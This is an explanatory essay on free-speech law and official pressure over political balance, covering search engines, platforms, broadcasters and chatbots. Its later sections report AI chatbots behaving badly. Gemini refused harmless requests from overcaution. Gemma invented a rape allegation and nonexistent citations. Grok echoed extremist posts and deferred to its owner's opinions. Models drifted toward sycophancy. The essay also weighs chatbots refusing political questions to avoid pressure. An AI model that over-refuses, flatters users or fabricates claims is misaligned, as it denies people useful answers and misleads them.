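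In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), eight New York residents who wrote in favour of democracy in China sued Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, for leaving their work out of its results. Judge Jesse Furman compared Baidu to the *Herald's* editors and ruled that it had a right to favour some political views over others. He rejected the bottleneck argument because users who disliked Baidu's results could turn to Google or Bing, so Baidu could not cut off access to the plaintiffs' work.

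Both rulings came from trial courts and do not bind other judges. Furman also avoided deciding whether this protection covers every search result. Neither case involved competition law, which the Supreme Court has applied to the press since at least 1945, when it ruled against the Associated Press. The rulings therefore do little to block a complaint like Foundem's.

### Florida, Texas and the common carrier

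The Florida and Texas laws of 2021 were the most ambitious attempts since the fairness doctrine to impose political balance on a private medium. Texas's law covered platforms with at least 50 million monthly users. It banned moderation by viewpoint and required platforms to let users appeal removals and to respond to complaints within 14 business days, according to *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case summary from the free-speech organisation FIRE. The state's attorney general could sue violators, though the law never defined "viewpoint", as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NetChoice v. Paxton* notes.

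Florida's law was longer. It protected posts by or about political candidates, barred platforms from banning candidates, gave special protection to news organisations, and required platforms to apply their standards consistently. Platforms could change their rules only once every 30 days. They also had to publish their standards, tell users how many people had seen their posts, and let users opt out of ranking.

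Texas's best argument was that platforms are common carriers, businesses like railways and telephone companies that must serve everyone on equal terms. A telephone company doesn't adopt its customers' opinions by transmitting their calls, so requiring it to carry every call doesn't force it to say anything. The federal appeals court for Texas, the Fifth Circuit, largely agreed in 2022. It held that removing posts was not protected speech and compared platforms to "indispensable conduits", as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton* reports. The Eleventh Circuit had already reached the opposite conclusion about Florida's law.

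In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the Eleventh Circuit on this point. Justice Elena Kagan drew a rule from *Tornillo*, *Turner* and a case about a Boston parade. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company carry other people's speech if the company expresses something by choosing what to include. Facebook and YouTube do this when they apply their content standards to their main feeds. It made no difference that they accept nearly everything, because the parade's organisers had also let in almost everyone and could still turn away the few messages they objected to.

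This undermines the common-carrier argument as applied to feeds. A telephone company offers to connect every lawful call, while Facebook publishes rules about what it will remove and removes a great deal. A legislature cannot turn a company that selects what it carries into a common carrier by relabelling it. But the precedents allow some compulsory hosting. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court once let a state make a shopping centre admit students who were collecting signatures, because the owner is not saying anything by choosing who may visit.

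Kagan also rejected Texas's openly stated purpose of correcting the mix of views on the platforms, and this part of the opinion matters most for any future balance rule. She held that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". Texas's law would fail even intermediate scrutiny, she wrote, because the state's interest was in which ideas people heard. The fairness doctrine had the same purpose, and the Supreme Court held in *Red Lion* that it was consistent with the First Amendment. *Moody* did not overrule *Red Lion*, so the purpose remains permissible for licensed broadcasters.

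### What *Moody* left open

The justices did not strike down either law. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole rather than its use against one company. To win, it had to show that each law had a substantial number of unconstitutional applications compared with its legitimate ones. Nobody had established whether the laws also covered direct messages and other services, so the Court told the lower courts to find out. It also left open whether platforms had to explain each removal to the affected user.

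Only five justices joined the part that applied the precedents to Texas. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, considered that part commentary that did not bind lower courts. Justice Clarence Thomas, one of the three, wrote separately that common-carrier law might still be relevant. Kagan did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online and not to the company's own content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who was in the majority, wondered whether technology might weaken the link between moderation and the people whose rights are at stake.

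Lower courts have used *Moody* both to block state internet laws and to lift orders against them. In April 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2025) lifted an order against a Mississippi internet law because the trial judge had not examined enough facts. A Virginia court relied on *Moody* to block a law limiting minors' daily time on social media, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026). The Texas case went back to the trial court in November 2024 for a fuller record. The trade groups NetChoice and CCIA then expanded their challenge to cover another Texas law, passed in 2025, in their *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025).

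The most detailed ruling since *Moody* is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026). Florida argued that the First Amendment did not apply because algorithms, not people, decided what users saw. Judge Robert Hinkle answered that people write the standards and build the algorithms that apply them, so the amendment covers "mixed curation", which is part human and part automated. He added that a platform devoted mainly to keeping users engaged might have to accept more regulation than a newspaper.

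Hinkle also found that some of Florida's provisions made little sense. One forbids platforms to place posts by or about candidates above or below other posts in a feed, or to make them more or less prominent. He noted that a post in a feed has to be above or below something, so a platform could comply only by shutting down. Florida replied that it had meant chronological order, but that was not in the law's text. Search neutrality failed on the same problem, since any ranking has to put some results above others.

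In his June 2026 ruling, Hinkle considered much of the law unconstitutional but sent the case to trial because the plaintiffs had challenged it so broadly. The parties had meanwhile kept following the part of the original injunction that the Eleventh Circuit approved in 2022. That court thought three of the challenged duties were probably valid: publishing standards, announcing changes to them and disclosing view counts. *Moody* vacated that decision, so its conclusions no longer bind anyone, but they suggest that a duty to disclose is more likely to survive in court than a duty to balance.

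### Looking for a substitute for scarcity

In Columbia Journalism Review's *Lessons for social media from the Fairness Doctrine* (2020), Philip Napoli, a professor of public policy at Duke University, proposes treating the combined data of a platform's users as public property. The data would take the place of the airwaves, and platforms would owe the public something in return for using it, as broadcasters do for using the spectrum. Napoli says this would require completely rethinking who owns data, and he doubts that the United States is ready for it. He also opposes reviving the fairness doctrine, because it encouraged journalists to present falsehoods as equal to facts.

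The proposal supplies the government grant that was missing in *Tornillo*, but only by creating it afterwards. Broadcasters received something that only the government could give them, whereas platforms collected their data themselves, from users who agreed to their terms. One company's use of data also doesn't stop another from holding a copy, so nobody needs a licensing agency to prevent interference. Even when speakers do use a public resource, the government doesn't gain unlimited control over them. In 1984 the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred public broadcasting stations from airing editorials if they accepted federal grants.

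Another approach relies on powers the regulator already has. *Fairness Doctrine 2.0* (Jayne, 2018) examines whether the FCC could reach online content by classifying the internet as a telecommunications service, as it had done to impose net neutrality on internet providers. Jayne, a critic of such regulation, thinks the FCC might find statutory authority this way, but that courts would probably strike down any attempt to police political speech. After *Moody*, that prediction looks sound, at least for companies that select what they show.

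Most of the remaining arguments rest on market concentration. Justice Thomas wrote in 2021 that the "concentrated control of so much speech" in a few private hands was unprecedented and that the law would soon have to respond. *Tornillo* and *Turner* are serious obstacles to justifying a balance rule on that ground, but neither stops the government from limiting concentration itself by breaking up companies, blocking mergers or opening bottlenecks to rivals.

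### Whether any of this fits chatbots

Only a few companies can afford the computing power needed to train and run the most advanced large language models, but this scarcity is different from the scarcity of broadcast frequencies. One company's data centre does not interfere with another's, and a company can get more chips by paying for them, whereas no amount of money would have created another VHF channel in Chicago. Computing power is much closer to newsprint. In *Tornillo*, the Supreme Court acknowledged that newsprint was sometimes in short supply and that a newspaper could not add pages indefinitely, and it treated these limits as a reason not to impose a reply law.

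The comparison to broadcasting would be stronger if the government began rationing computing power and denying it to some American developers. It could then argue, as in *Red Lion*, that the developers who received it held a privilege on behalf of everyone else. Subsidies and tax breaks would not be enough, since newspapers have had those too.

How concentrated the chatbot market is in 2026 depends on whether it includes the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. In May, two congressmen wrote to seven AI companies about the midterms, more than the number of daily newspapers most American cities ever had. A few of those companies make the strongest models and serve most users, but none has a share close to the 90 percent that Google built up in search unless the summaries are counted. The summaries reach people who never chose to use a chatbot, so they are the best candidate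 for a dominant position.

The more convincing bottleneck is the search engine that chatbots rely on. A model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so developers connect it to a search engine for recent events, a practice they call grounding. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas* argues that this makes Google's rivals depend on Google. Google receives nine times as many searches a day as all its competitors combined, and a federal court found that Microsoft would need 17.5 years to gather the user data Google collects in 13 months. OpenAI asked to use Google's search for ChatGPT, and Google refused.

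To prove the harm, the article cites a test from October 2025, in which its author asked several chatbots about the previous month's killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative commentator. Google's Gemini answered correctly, while ChatGPT and Claude answered as if he were alive. This is weak evidence about the search index. Every major search engine had the news, including those available to Google's rivals, so it is more likely that the two chatbots answered without searching. The figures on user data are better evidence, but they concern obscure and very recent questions, where Google's advantage is greatest, and have little to do with a chatbot's opinion of the minimum wage.

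Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, weaken the bottleneck argument further. Someone who dislikes the politics of a company's chatbot can run one of these instead, or pay a hosting service to run it, whereas a cable subscriber in 1992 could not build a second cable system. The best open-weight models trail the leading commercial models by some months, but that matters little for political questions.

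The availability of other assistants doesn't completely defeat the bottleneck argument, because *Turner* depended on what people did in practice. Cable viewers could in theory have kept an antenna, but Congress found that most of them did not or could not. If nearly everyone used the assistant that came with their phone and never changed it, a court might see a bottleneck despite the alternatives. Someone making that case would need strong evidence that people rarely switch, since opening another chatbot takes a few seconds.

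Common carriage fits chatbots even less well than it fits feeds, because a carrier delivers messages that someone else wrote, while a chatbot composes its answers. Whether those answers are anyone's speech is a separate dispute. A legislature could still try to apply the idea narrowly, by barring an AI company from selling its service to one party's campaign while refusing to sell it to the other's. That rule would regulate access to the service but not the content of the model's answers.

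The same is true of the bottleneck argument. If a court or Congress made Google supply search results to rival chatbots on fair terms, more companies could answer questions about this morning's news, but officials would gain no say in their answers.

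## Official pressure without a formal rule

Officials who have no legal power over what a company says can still press it to change. This is usually called jawboning, and it covers both threats and persuasion without a formal order. Typically, an official accuses the company of bias and an agency or committee demands documents while the company needs something from the government, such as approval for a merger. The company then makes a change and describes it as voluntary.

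In October 2024, Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, sued CBS, accusing it of deceptively editing a *60 Minutes* interview with his opponent, Kamala Harris. After he took office, the FCC demanded the full transcript while it was reviewing a merger between CBS's owner, Paramount, and Skydance, a film company. Paramount paid $16 million to settle the suit, and Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS. The FCC approved the merger in July 2025, about three weeks after the settlement. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said the lawsuit had nothing to do with the review, and an outsider would find it very hard to prove otherwise.

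Courts offer little help at any point in this sequence. Officials are free to criticise companies, and an accusation changes nobody's legal rights. Agencies have wide powers to ask for information, and judges often refuse to hear an objection until the agency tries to enforce its request. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, which includes most committee inquiries. While a merger or licence is pending, the agency has made no decision for a court to review, and it can usually give a lawful reason for the delay. A company that has given in seldom wants to sue its regulator. The people whose programme or posts have been removed may want to sue, but they have to prove that the government was responsible.

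### Persuasion and coercion

The basic precedent is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from indecent reading. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it sent a wholesale distributor lists of publications it found objectionable, thanked him in advance for his cooperation, and reminded him that it recommended prosecutions for obscenity. A police officer then called to ask what he had done about the lists. The distributor withdrew the books, and the publishers sued and won. The Court did not accept that he had acted voluntarily, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" to prosecute them.

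*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same reasoning to a regulator. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which was investigating insurance policies that the NRA, a gun-rights group, offered its members. According to the NRA, she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, was unconstitutional. Vullo could criticise the NRA harshly and try to persuade insurers to drop it, but she could not use her power over them to punish its speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences for refusing. No single factor is decisive. In July 2025 an appeals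 court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, two states and five social media users said that Biden administration officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. Officials had pushed, sometimes angrily, but Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. They wanted an order against future pressure, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their posts because of something a particular official had done. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had started doing so before many of their contacts with officials. Officials were also contacting the platforms much less often by the time of the lawsuit.

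The Court therefore never decided whether the officials had coerced anyone. Justice Alito, joined by two other justices in dissent, thought one of the users had proved enough to sue. He warned that a coercive campaign "carried out with enough sophistication" might now escape review. His warning seems right for campaigns carried out in private against companies that already have a policy on the subject. In *Bantam Books*, by contrast, the commission had put the publishers' titles on a list, so it was clear why the books had disappeared.

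### The FCC and the networks

Broadcasting in 2025 and 2026 provides an unusually full record of official pressure, because Carr's FCC has not been especially secretive and the companies it pressed hold licences. One of the FCC's tools was its news distortion policy, which lets it act against a station that deliberately falsifies the news. The FCC had traditionally required evidence from outside the broadcast, such as testimony that a manager ordered the falsification.

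On January 16, 2025, days before Trump's inauguration, FCC staff rejected complaints about ABC, CBS and NBC stations and an objection to renewing the licence of a Fox station. The FCC revived the three complaints within a week of Carr taking over, but not the Fox objection, according to ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The ABC case, which concerned the network's fact-checking of a presidential debate, was still open in August 2026. A group of former FCC officials pressed for an end to the news distortion policy (Techdirt, *Former FCC Officials Push To Kill Dated ‘News Distortion’ Rule*, 2025), but it is still in place. The FCC has since dismissed an advocacy group's petition about the policy, and the D.C. Circuit declined to make the agency respond to a request to repeal it, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Bid To Force FCC Action On News Policy*.

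In September 2025, ABC late-night host Jimmy Kimmel criticised the reaction of Trump and his supporters to the killing of Charlie Kirk. Carr said on a podcast that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way", and that companies could act on Kimmel or there would be more work for the FCC. Nexstar, a station owner that needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion merger, said it would stop carrying the show. ABC suspended Kimmel within hours of Carr's remarks and brought him back in less than a week.

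This was an explicit threat. Yet when ABC sued the FCC a year later, its complaint still called the suspension an exercise of the network's own "editorial judgment". Admitting that it had obeyed an official would have embarrassed the company and invited further demands. But when a company insists it acted freely, it makes coercion harder for anyone else to prove.

#### Talk shows and equal time

The equal-time rule gave the FCC a different kind of leverage. In 2006, FCC staff ruled that interviews on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* counted as news, and many broadcasters had since treated talk shows as exempt. On January 21, 2026, the FCC (2026) issued guidance saying that the ruling covered only Leno's programme. The FCC said it had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify, and that a show "motivated by partisan purposes" would not. It encouraged stations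 to file the paperwork that the rule requires and to petition for an exemption if they wanted certainty, but it did not order them to do anything.

The guidance followed a count by the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog. In the second half of 2025, 31 Democrats appeared on late-night shows but not one elected Republican did, according to the Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions*. The imbalance is striking, but the count doesn't show whom the programmes invited or who declined. It also has little to do with the equal-time rule, because a host could interview Democratic politicians every night without triggering the rule if none of them was running for office.

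In February 2026 Stephen Colbert told viewers that CBS's lawyers had stopped him from airing an interview with James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. He put it on YouTube, where the equal-time rule does not apply, and millions watched it. CBS said it had not forbidden the interview, but had advised that airing it could entitle Talarico's primary opponents to equal time and had suggested ways to provide it. The FCC had issued no order about the interview. Even by CBS's account, the guidance had turned an ordinary booking into a legal problem, and the easiest solution was to keep the candidate off television. CBS had already announced that Colbert's show would end in May. Talarico won the Senate seat in November, so the episode evidently did him no lasting harm.

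ABC had a stronger legal position, because FCC staff had exempted its daytime show *The View* from the equal-time rule in 2002. Talarico appeared on the show on February 2, 2026. Nine days later the FCC sent an inquiry to ABC's Houston station. In March it ordered the station to request a new ruling on the exemption and gave it less than 24 hours to confirm that it would. In July the FCC demanded two years of the show's staff messages about candidates and a list of individual employees' political donations. Talk radio, where most hosts are conservative, faced nothing similar. The rule covers radio too, but Carr said he saw no need to enforce it there.

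*The View* has not had a candidate on since Talarico. ABC told the court that it had passed over several possible guests and dropped some video clips because of the pressure. Like the broadcasters who testified against the fairness doctrine in 1985, ABC had an interest in describing the harm as serious. But its evidence is better than theirs because anyone can check the guest list, and because *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (Tani, 2026) reported the change six weeks before ABC sued. The FCC asked for public comment on the exemption in May, and the 2002 ruling was still in force in August.

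#### The threat to ABC's licences

On April 27, 2026, Trump demanded that ABC fire Kimmel over a joke about the first lady. The next day the FCC ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply for licence renewal within 30 days, although none of the licences expired before December 2028. The FCC had not called in a licence early for more than half a century. "If you didn't take us seriously, now you should," Carr told the *Financial Times*. In July ABC chose not to broadcast a presidential address live, and Carr said the FCC would consider that in its review.

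Disney, which owns ABC, sued in August. The FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026) says that the agency had been investigating Disney for more than a year over diversity policies that might amount to illegal discrimination, that it considered Disney's answers deficient, and that its regulations allow early renewal in such cases. The motion also argues that the review had not harmed ABC, because a station may keep broadcasting while its application is pending, and that Congress had assigned challenges to FCC orders to the appeals courts.

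Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington rejected these arguments on November 25 and halted the review while the case continues. She called it "not a close case". She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences (NPR, *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump*, 2026), and found that Disney had answered the FCC's questions about diversity. She did not think ABC had to wait for a decision on its licences, because the prospect of losing them was enough to "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness" (quoted in Reason, *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses*, 2026). *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026) reports that the FCC will appeal.

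The plaintiffs in *Murthy* had failed, but ABC succeeded because it was the target of the pressure and did not have to guess at another company's motives. The president and Carr had also said publicly what they wanted. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, called the FCC "a paper tiger whose threats crumble when challenged" (quoted in Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*).

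The ruling gave ABC only late and partial protection. It came three weeks after the midterm elections, and *The View* had kept candidates off for the whole campaign. ABC had also asked for an order against "any actions, formal or informal" meant to coerce it. AliKhan refused because the network had not specified the future threats, according to Kunzelman and Bedayn (*Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*). Her order stops the licence review but leaves Carr free to criticise ABC on podcasts. Disney, ABC's owner, was also slow to fight. In December 2024 it agreed to pay $16 million, including legal fees, to settle a suit that Trump had brought against ABC News, and it went to court over the licences only after a new chief executive took over in March 2026.

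Nobody knows how much other broadcasters have changed. Carr boasted to a conservative conference in March 2026 that Trump was winning against the "fake news media", and listed presenters who had left their jobs. Some had worked for CNN and MSNBC, cable channels that the FCC doesn't license, so Carr was taking credit for at least some decisions that other people made. A better example is KCBS, a San Francisco radio station that the FCC investigated for reporting on the movements of immigration agents. The station demoted an anchor and cut back its political programming, according to an Associated Press report that ABC cited.

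### From a study of spam to a letter from the FTC

Accusations of bias often follow a disputed measurement. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms During US Election 2020* (2022), four computer scientists at North Carolina State University tested whether email providers treated the two parties' messages alike. They opened 102 accounts with Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, signed them up to candidates' mailing lists and recorded which emails went to spam over five months. In accounts that nobody used, Gmail sent most emails from Republican candidates to spam but only a small share of those from Democrats. Outlook and Yahoo sent a larger share of Democrats' emails to spam, but the gap was much smaller.

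The researchers saw no reason to think that anyone at Google had intended this. Spam filters learn from what users report as spam and respond to how a sender builds its mailing list and how often it sends email, so differences in the two parties' emailing habits could have produced a gap. Muhammad Shahzad, one of the researchers, complained to *The Washington Post* that people were misrepresenting the study. He said Gmail's lean almost disappeared once an account's owner began moving wanted messages out of the spam folder.

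Republicans cited the first result. In August 2022, the Federal Election Commission allowed Google to run a trial that let campaigns bypass Gmail's usual spam filter, but the Republican National Committee did not join. The committee sued Google in October, alleging that Gmail sent nearly all of its emails to spam at the end of each month, when the committee usually raised the most money. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2023, mainly because the committee had not alleged enough to suggest that Google filtered its emails in bad faith. Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from many suits over what they carry or filter, covers spam filtering done in good faith. The judge dismissed an amended version of the suit in 2024. The election commission had already rejected a separate complaint.

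The accusation returned in August 2025, when Targeted Victory, a Republican campaign firm, said Gmail was flagging emails that linked to the party's donation site but not similar ones that linked to the Democrats' site. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, then wrote to Google's parent company that partisan filtering might violate Section 5 and could lead to an investigation. Google replied that its filters apply the same criteria to every sender, whatever their politics.

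Ferguson was not suing anyone, so his letter did not have to meet the standard that the lawsuit had failed to meet. He could rely on press reports and leave Google to decide how seriously to take them. Under the test in *Vullo*, the letter has some features of coercion, since it came from an official with power over Google and mentioned legal consequences. But officials must be able to warn companies that they may be breaking the law, and a court would probably hesitate to treat a single warning as a threat. Google would have a better case if the FTC followed up with demands that made sense only as punishment.

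### Letters to the makers of chatbots

Officials have been writing to chatbot companies about answers on politics since at least August 2024. That month five secretaries of state, who oversee elections in their states, wrote to Elon Musk about his company's chatbot, Grok. Four were Democrats and one was a Republican. After President Biden withdrew from the race, Grok had wrongly told users that the deadline for putting a new candidate on the ballot had passed in nine states. Within weeks of the letter, Grok was directing people with questions about voting to Vote.gov. The complaint was about a factual error, which Musk's company could correct without taking a political side.

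Andrew Bailey, Missouri's attorney general, made much less clear demands in July 2025, when he wrote to four companies about how chatbots had ranked presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the answers might violate the state's consumer-protection law. He demanded internal documents about how the companies chose or suppressed material in producing answers, which could cover much of the work of building a language model. His evidence was a published test of six chatbots on one question. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot, Copilot, had apparently declined to rank the presidents. Bailey left in September to join the FBI without having sued any of the companies, and none had announced a change to its chatbot.

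The other companies could have tried to avoid more of these letters by making their chatbots decline such requests too, though Copilot's case suggests that this might not have worked. Refusing would still be tempting, as dropping a programme was for stations because it was cheaper than answering a fairness complaint.

In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about restricting what AI systems could say, going back to January 2020. He did not write to Musk's xAI. Congress has a legitimate interest in whether officials pressed companies to censor chatbots, and *Murthy* makes it more important that someone other than a court can find out. But a company that has to hand over five years of correspondence about bias may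 decide to stop discussing the subject with the government, or to adjust its models before the committee asks about them.

Jordan's longer investigation of social media has produced results. In September 2025 Google's lawyers told the committee that Biden officials had pressed the company to remove posts about Covid-19 that did not break its rules, and called this pressure "unacceptable and wrong". They also said YouTube would let people apply to return if it had banned them under Covid-19 and election rules it had since dropped. The inquiry into official pressure thus ended with a platform changing what it carried, which satisfied the officials running the inquiry.

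Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to leading AI companies in July 2025, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of political neutrality. Markey argued that the order was unconstitutional and urged the companies to resist it. His letter was also an official's attempt to influence what chatbots say, but it is hard to see as coercion. Markey belonged to the minority party and did not control an agency or a committee, so he had almost nothing to threaten the companies with, which also made his letter much less likely to work. Companies seldom publish their replies to such letters, and neither Markey's letter nor Jordan's led to a visible change in a chatbot.

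The fastest change came in the autumn of 2025. At an October Senate hearing on how the Biden administration had informally pressured technology companies, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked a Google executive about false statements the company's AI had made about a conservative activist. She then wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma, one of its smaller models, had invented a rape allegation against her and cited news articles that did not exist. She called this part of a pattern of bias against conservatives and told Google to shut the model down until it could control it. Within a couple of days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it. Google said it had intended the model for software developers, not for answering factual questions, and kept it available to developers.

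Google had an excellent reason to act no matter who complained, because the allegation about Senator Blackburn was false and seriously defamatory. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Google will yield to complaints about political opinions. But it shows how quickly a company can withdraw a model when a senator objects, and how easily a complaint about factual error can become one about bias. Blackburn had one invented story about herself and a similar complaint from another person. To show a pattern of political bias, she would have needed evidence that the model invented such stories about conservatives more often than about liberals.

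Chatbot companies don't hold broadcast licences, but they need government approval for mergers, permits for data centres and, in some cases, government contracts. A company is probably more likely to comply with an official's letter if the official controls more of what it needs and if it can comply easily. Complying is easier for an AI company than for a television network. An AI company can change its chatbot's instructions without telling anyone, whereas ABC had to suspend a famous presenter in front of millions of viewers.

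A user who suspected that officials were behind such a change would have an even weaker case than the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, who could at least point to posts that had disappeared. Someone who gets a bland answer about a president would have to show that the chatbot would otherwise have answered differently, that an official's demand was the reason, and that this was likely to happen again. The company would know all this, but it would be unlikely to sue if it had already decided to comply.

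## How slant enters a chatbot and how it is measured

Pressure from officials can change a chatbot's politics, but so can the developer's own decisions. The developer chooses the text a model is trained on, the answers it learns to give and the instructions it runs under. Most of those decisions have nothing to do with politics, but together they can produce a slant that nobody at the company intended.

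### Where a lean can start

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. They choose which sites to collect and what to filter out, but they can't foresee what the model will pick up about gun control or taxes. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a Washington Post investigation (Schaul, 2026), reports that Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan thinks the data tends to reflect the values of people in rich, educated, Western democracies. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique of that investigation on the forum LessWrong, adds that text from around the world can make a model look left-wing to Americans. For example, conservatives in most English-speaking countries accept public health care.

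Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Human raters compare answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. The developer may also write out principles and reward answers that follow them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several principles the company has used since early 2024. For example, the model should answer so that nobody could tell whether it is conservative or liberal, and it should show respect for traditional values as well as progressive ones.

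The company picks the raters and writes the principles, but training can have effects the company did not plan. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, cite research by Suyash Fulay and others in which training for truthfulness alone produced a left-leaning bias. This may be because the better-supported answer on subjects such as climate change is the one Americans associate with liberals, or because the training examples leaned left. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, think this encourages sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

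The system prompt is the easiest thing to change, because changing it requires no further training. Anthropic uses Claude's system prompt to ask for balanced information and neutral wording, and reports that this makes a substantial difference but isn't foolproof. When Phan and colleagues tried Anthropic's published instructions on Claude models, the models treated left and right more alike, but their answers became less helpful by about the same amount.

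When a chatbot searches the web before answering, the pages it finds can add their own slant. The developer picks the search engine and may favour certain publishers, but it doesn't know what those publishers will write in the future. According to Fox News, critics including the Media Research Center complain that chatbots rely on left-wing outlets. No ranking of web pages is neutral, so a chatbot that depends on search inherits that problem.

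### Gemini's soldiers and Grok's posts

In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 got images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for America's founders produced similar results, and Gemini refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. In a company blog post, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior Google executive, wrote that Google had tuned the image feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The tuning was meant for requests such as a picture of football players, where the user may not want them all to look alike. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

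Critics on the right considered the pictures proof of ideology, while Google called them a mistake. Both were partly right. Google had chosen to show varied people, which is a value judgement, but it had not meant to misrepresent history.

Grok's failures in 2025 began much later in the process. On May 14, Grok's account on X started answering posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt that morning to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to review future changes and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

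In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours, not the underlying language model. The update had restored old instructions to be blunt, not to fear offending politically correct people, and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. When users posted extremist views, Grok echoed them. Grok 4, released that month, also sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. xAI explained that when a user asked what Grok thought, the model had no opinion to give and searched for what the company or Musk had said.

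Outsiders cannot verify most of these explanations. The July case was a partial exception because xAI had published its prompts, which showed that it had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Publishing prompts helps much less in a case like Gemini's, where the cause may lie in training.

### Why there is no neutral model underneath

If developers responded to failures like these by removing their steering, they would be releasing a base model, which has been through only the first stage of training and simply continues text. Given a question about abortion, it might produce an answer, a list of further questions or an angry forum thread. Its politics would still depend on which text its developer collected.

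Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, found that base models also lean left, though more mildly than finished chatbots. This suggests that post-training usually adds to the lean, but it doesn't show how far either kind of model is from neutral. Chatbots have no reference point like the newest-first feed that Twitter's researchers could compare with the ranked feed.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that a middle position is still a position and that silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. A chatbot can refuse to answer, offer related facts without answering the question, present every reasonable view, or label its answer as slanted. Its developer can make it treat all users and mirrored requests alike, tailor it to each user's politics,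 or publish its known biases. The last option is a market of chatbots with different politics.

Others prefer to judge a chatbot by its accuracy, which in practice often means matching expert consensus. Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a funding proposal by David Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, points out that neutrality and accuracy can conflict. For example, it is inaccurate to stay neutral between a true claim and a false one.

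### One question about tariffs

Suppose a user asks, "Should the United States raise tariffs on imports?" A refusal favours neither party but gives the user no information. An answer that presents several views would include the arguments for tariffs, such as protecting factories and national security, and the arguments against them, such as higher prices and foreign retaliation. Its author still has to decide how many views are reasonable and how much space each deserves.

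Most economists think broad tariffs do more harm than good, but in 2026 a chatbot answer based on that consensus sounds like criticism of a Republican president. The LessWrong critique notes that before Trump most Republicans would have proudly cited the same evidence, so only the answer's apparent politics has changed. The consensus also covers only part of the question, because someone may accept that tariffs raise prices and still want them to help steel towns.

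Suppose one user asks a chatbot for an essay in favour of tariffs and another asks for one against them. Treating the requests alike means writing two equally strong essays, neither of which would tell the reader where most economists stand. If the chatbot adds a warning about the economic evidence only to the essay in favour, it is accurate but treats the requests differently. If it adds equally strong warnings to both, it misrepresents the evidence. No wording satisfies every standard, so the developer has to decide which standards matter most.

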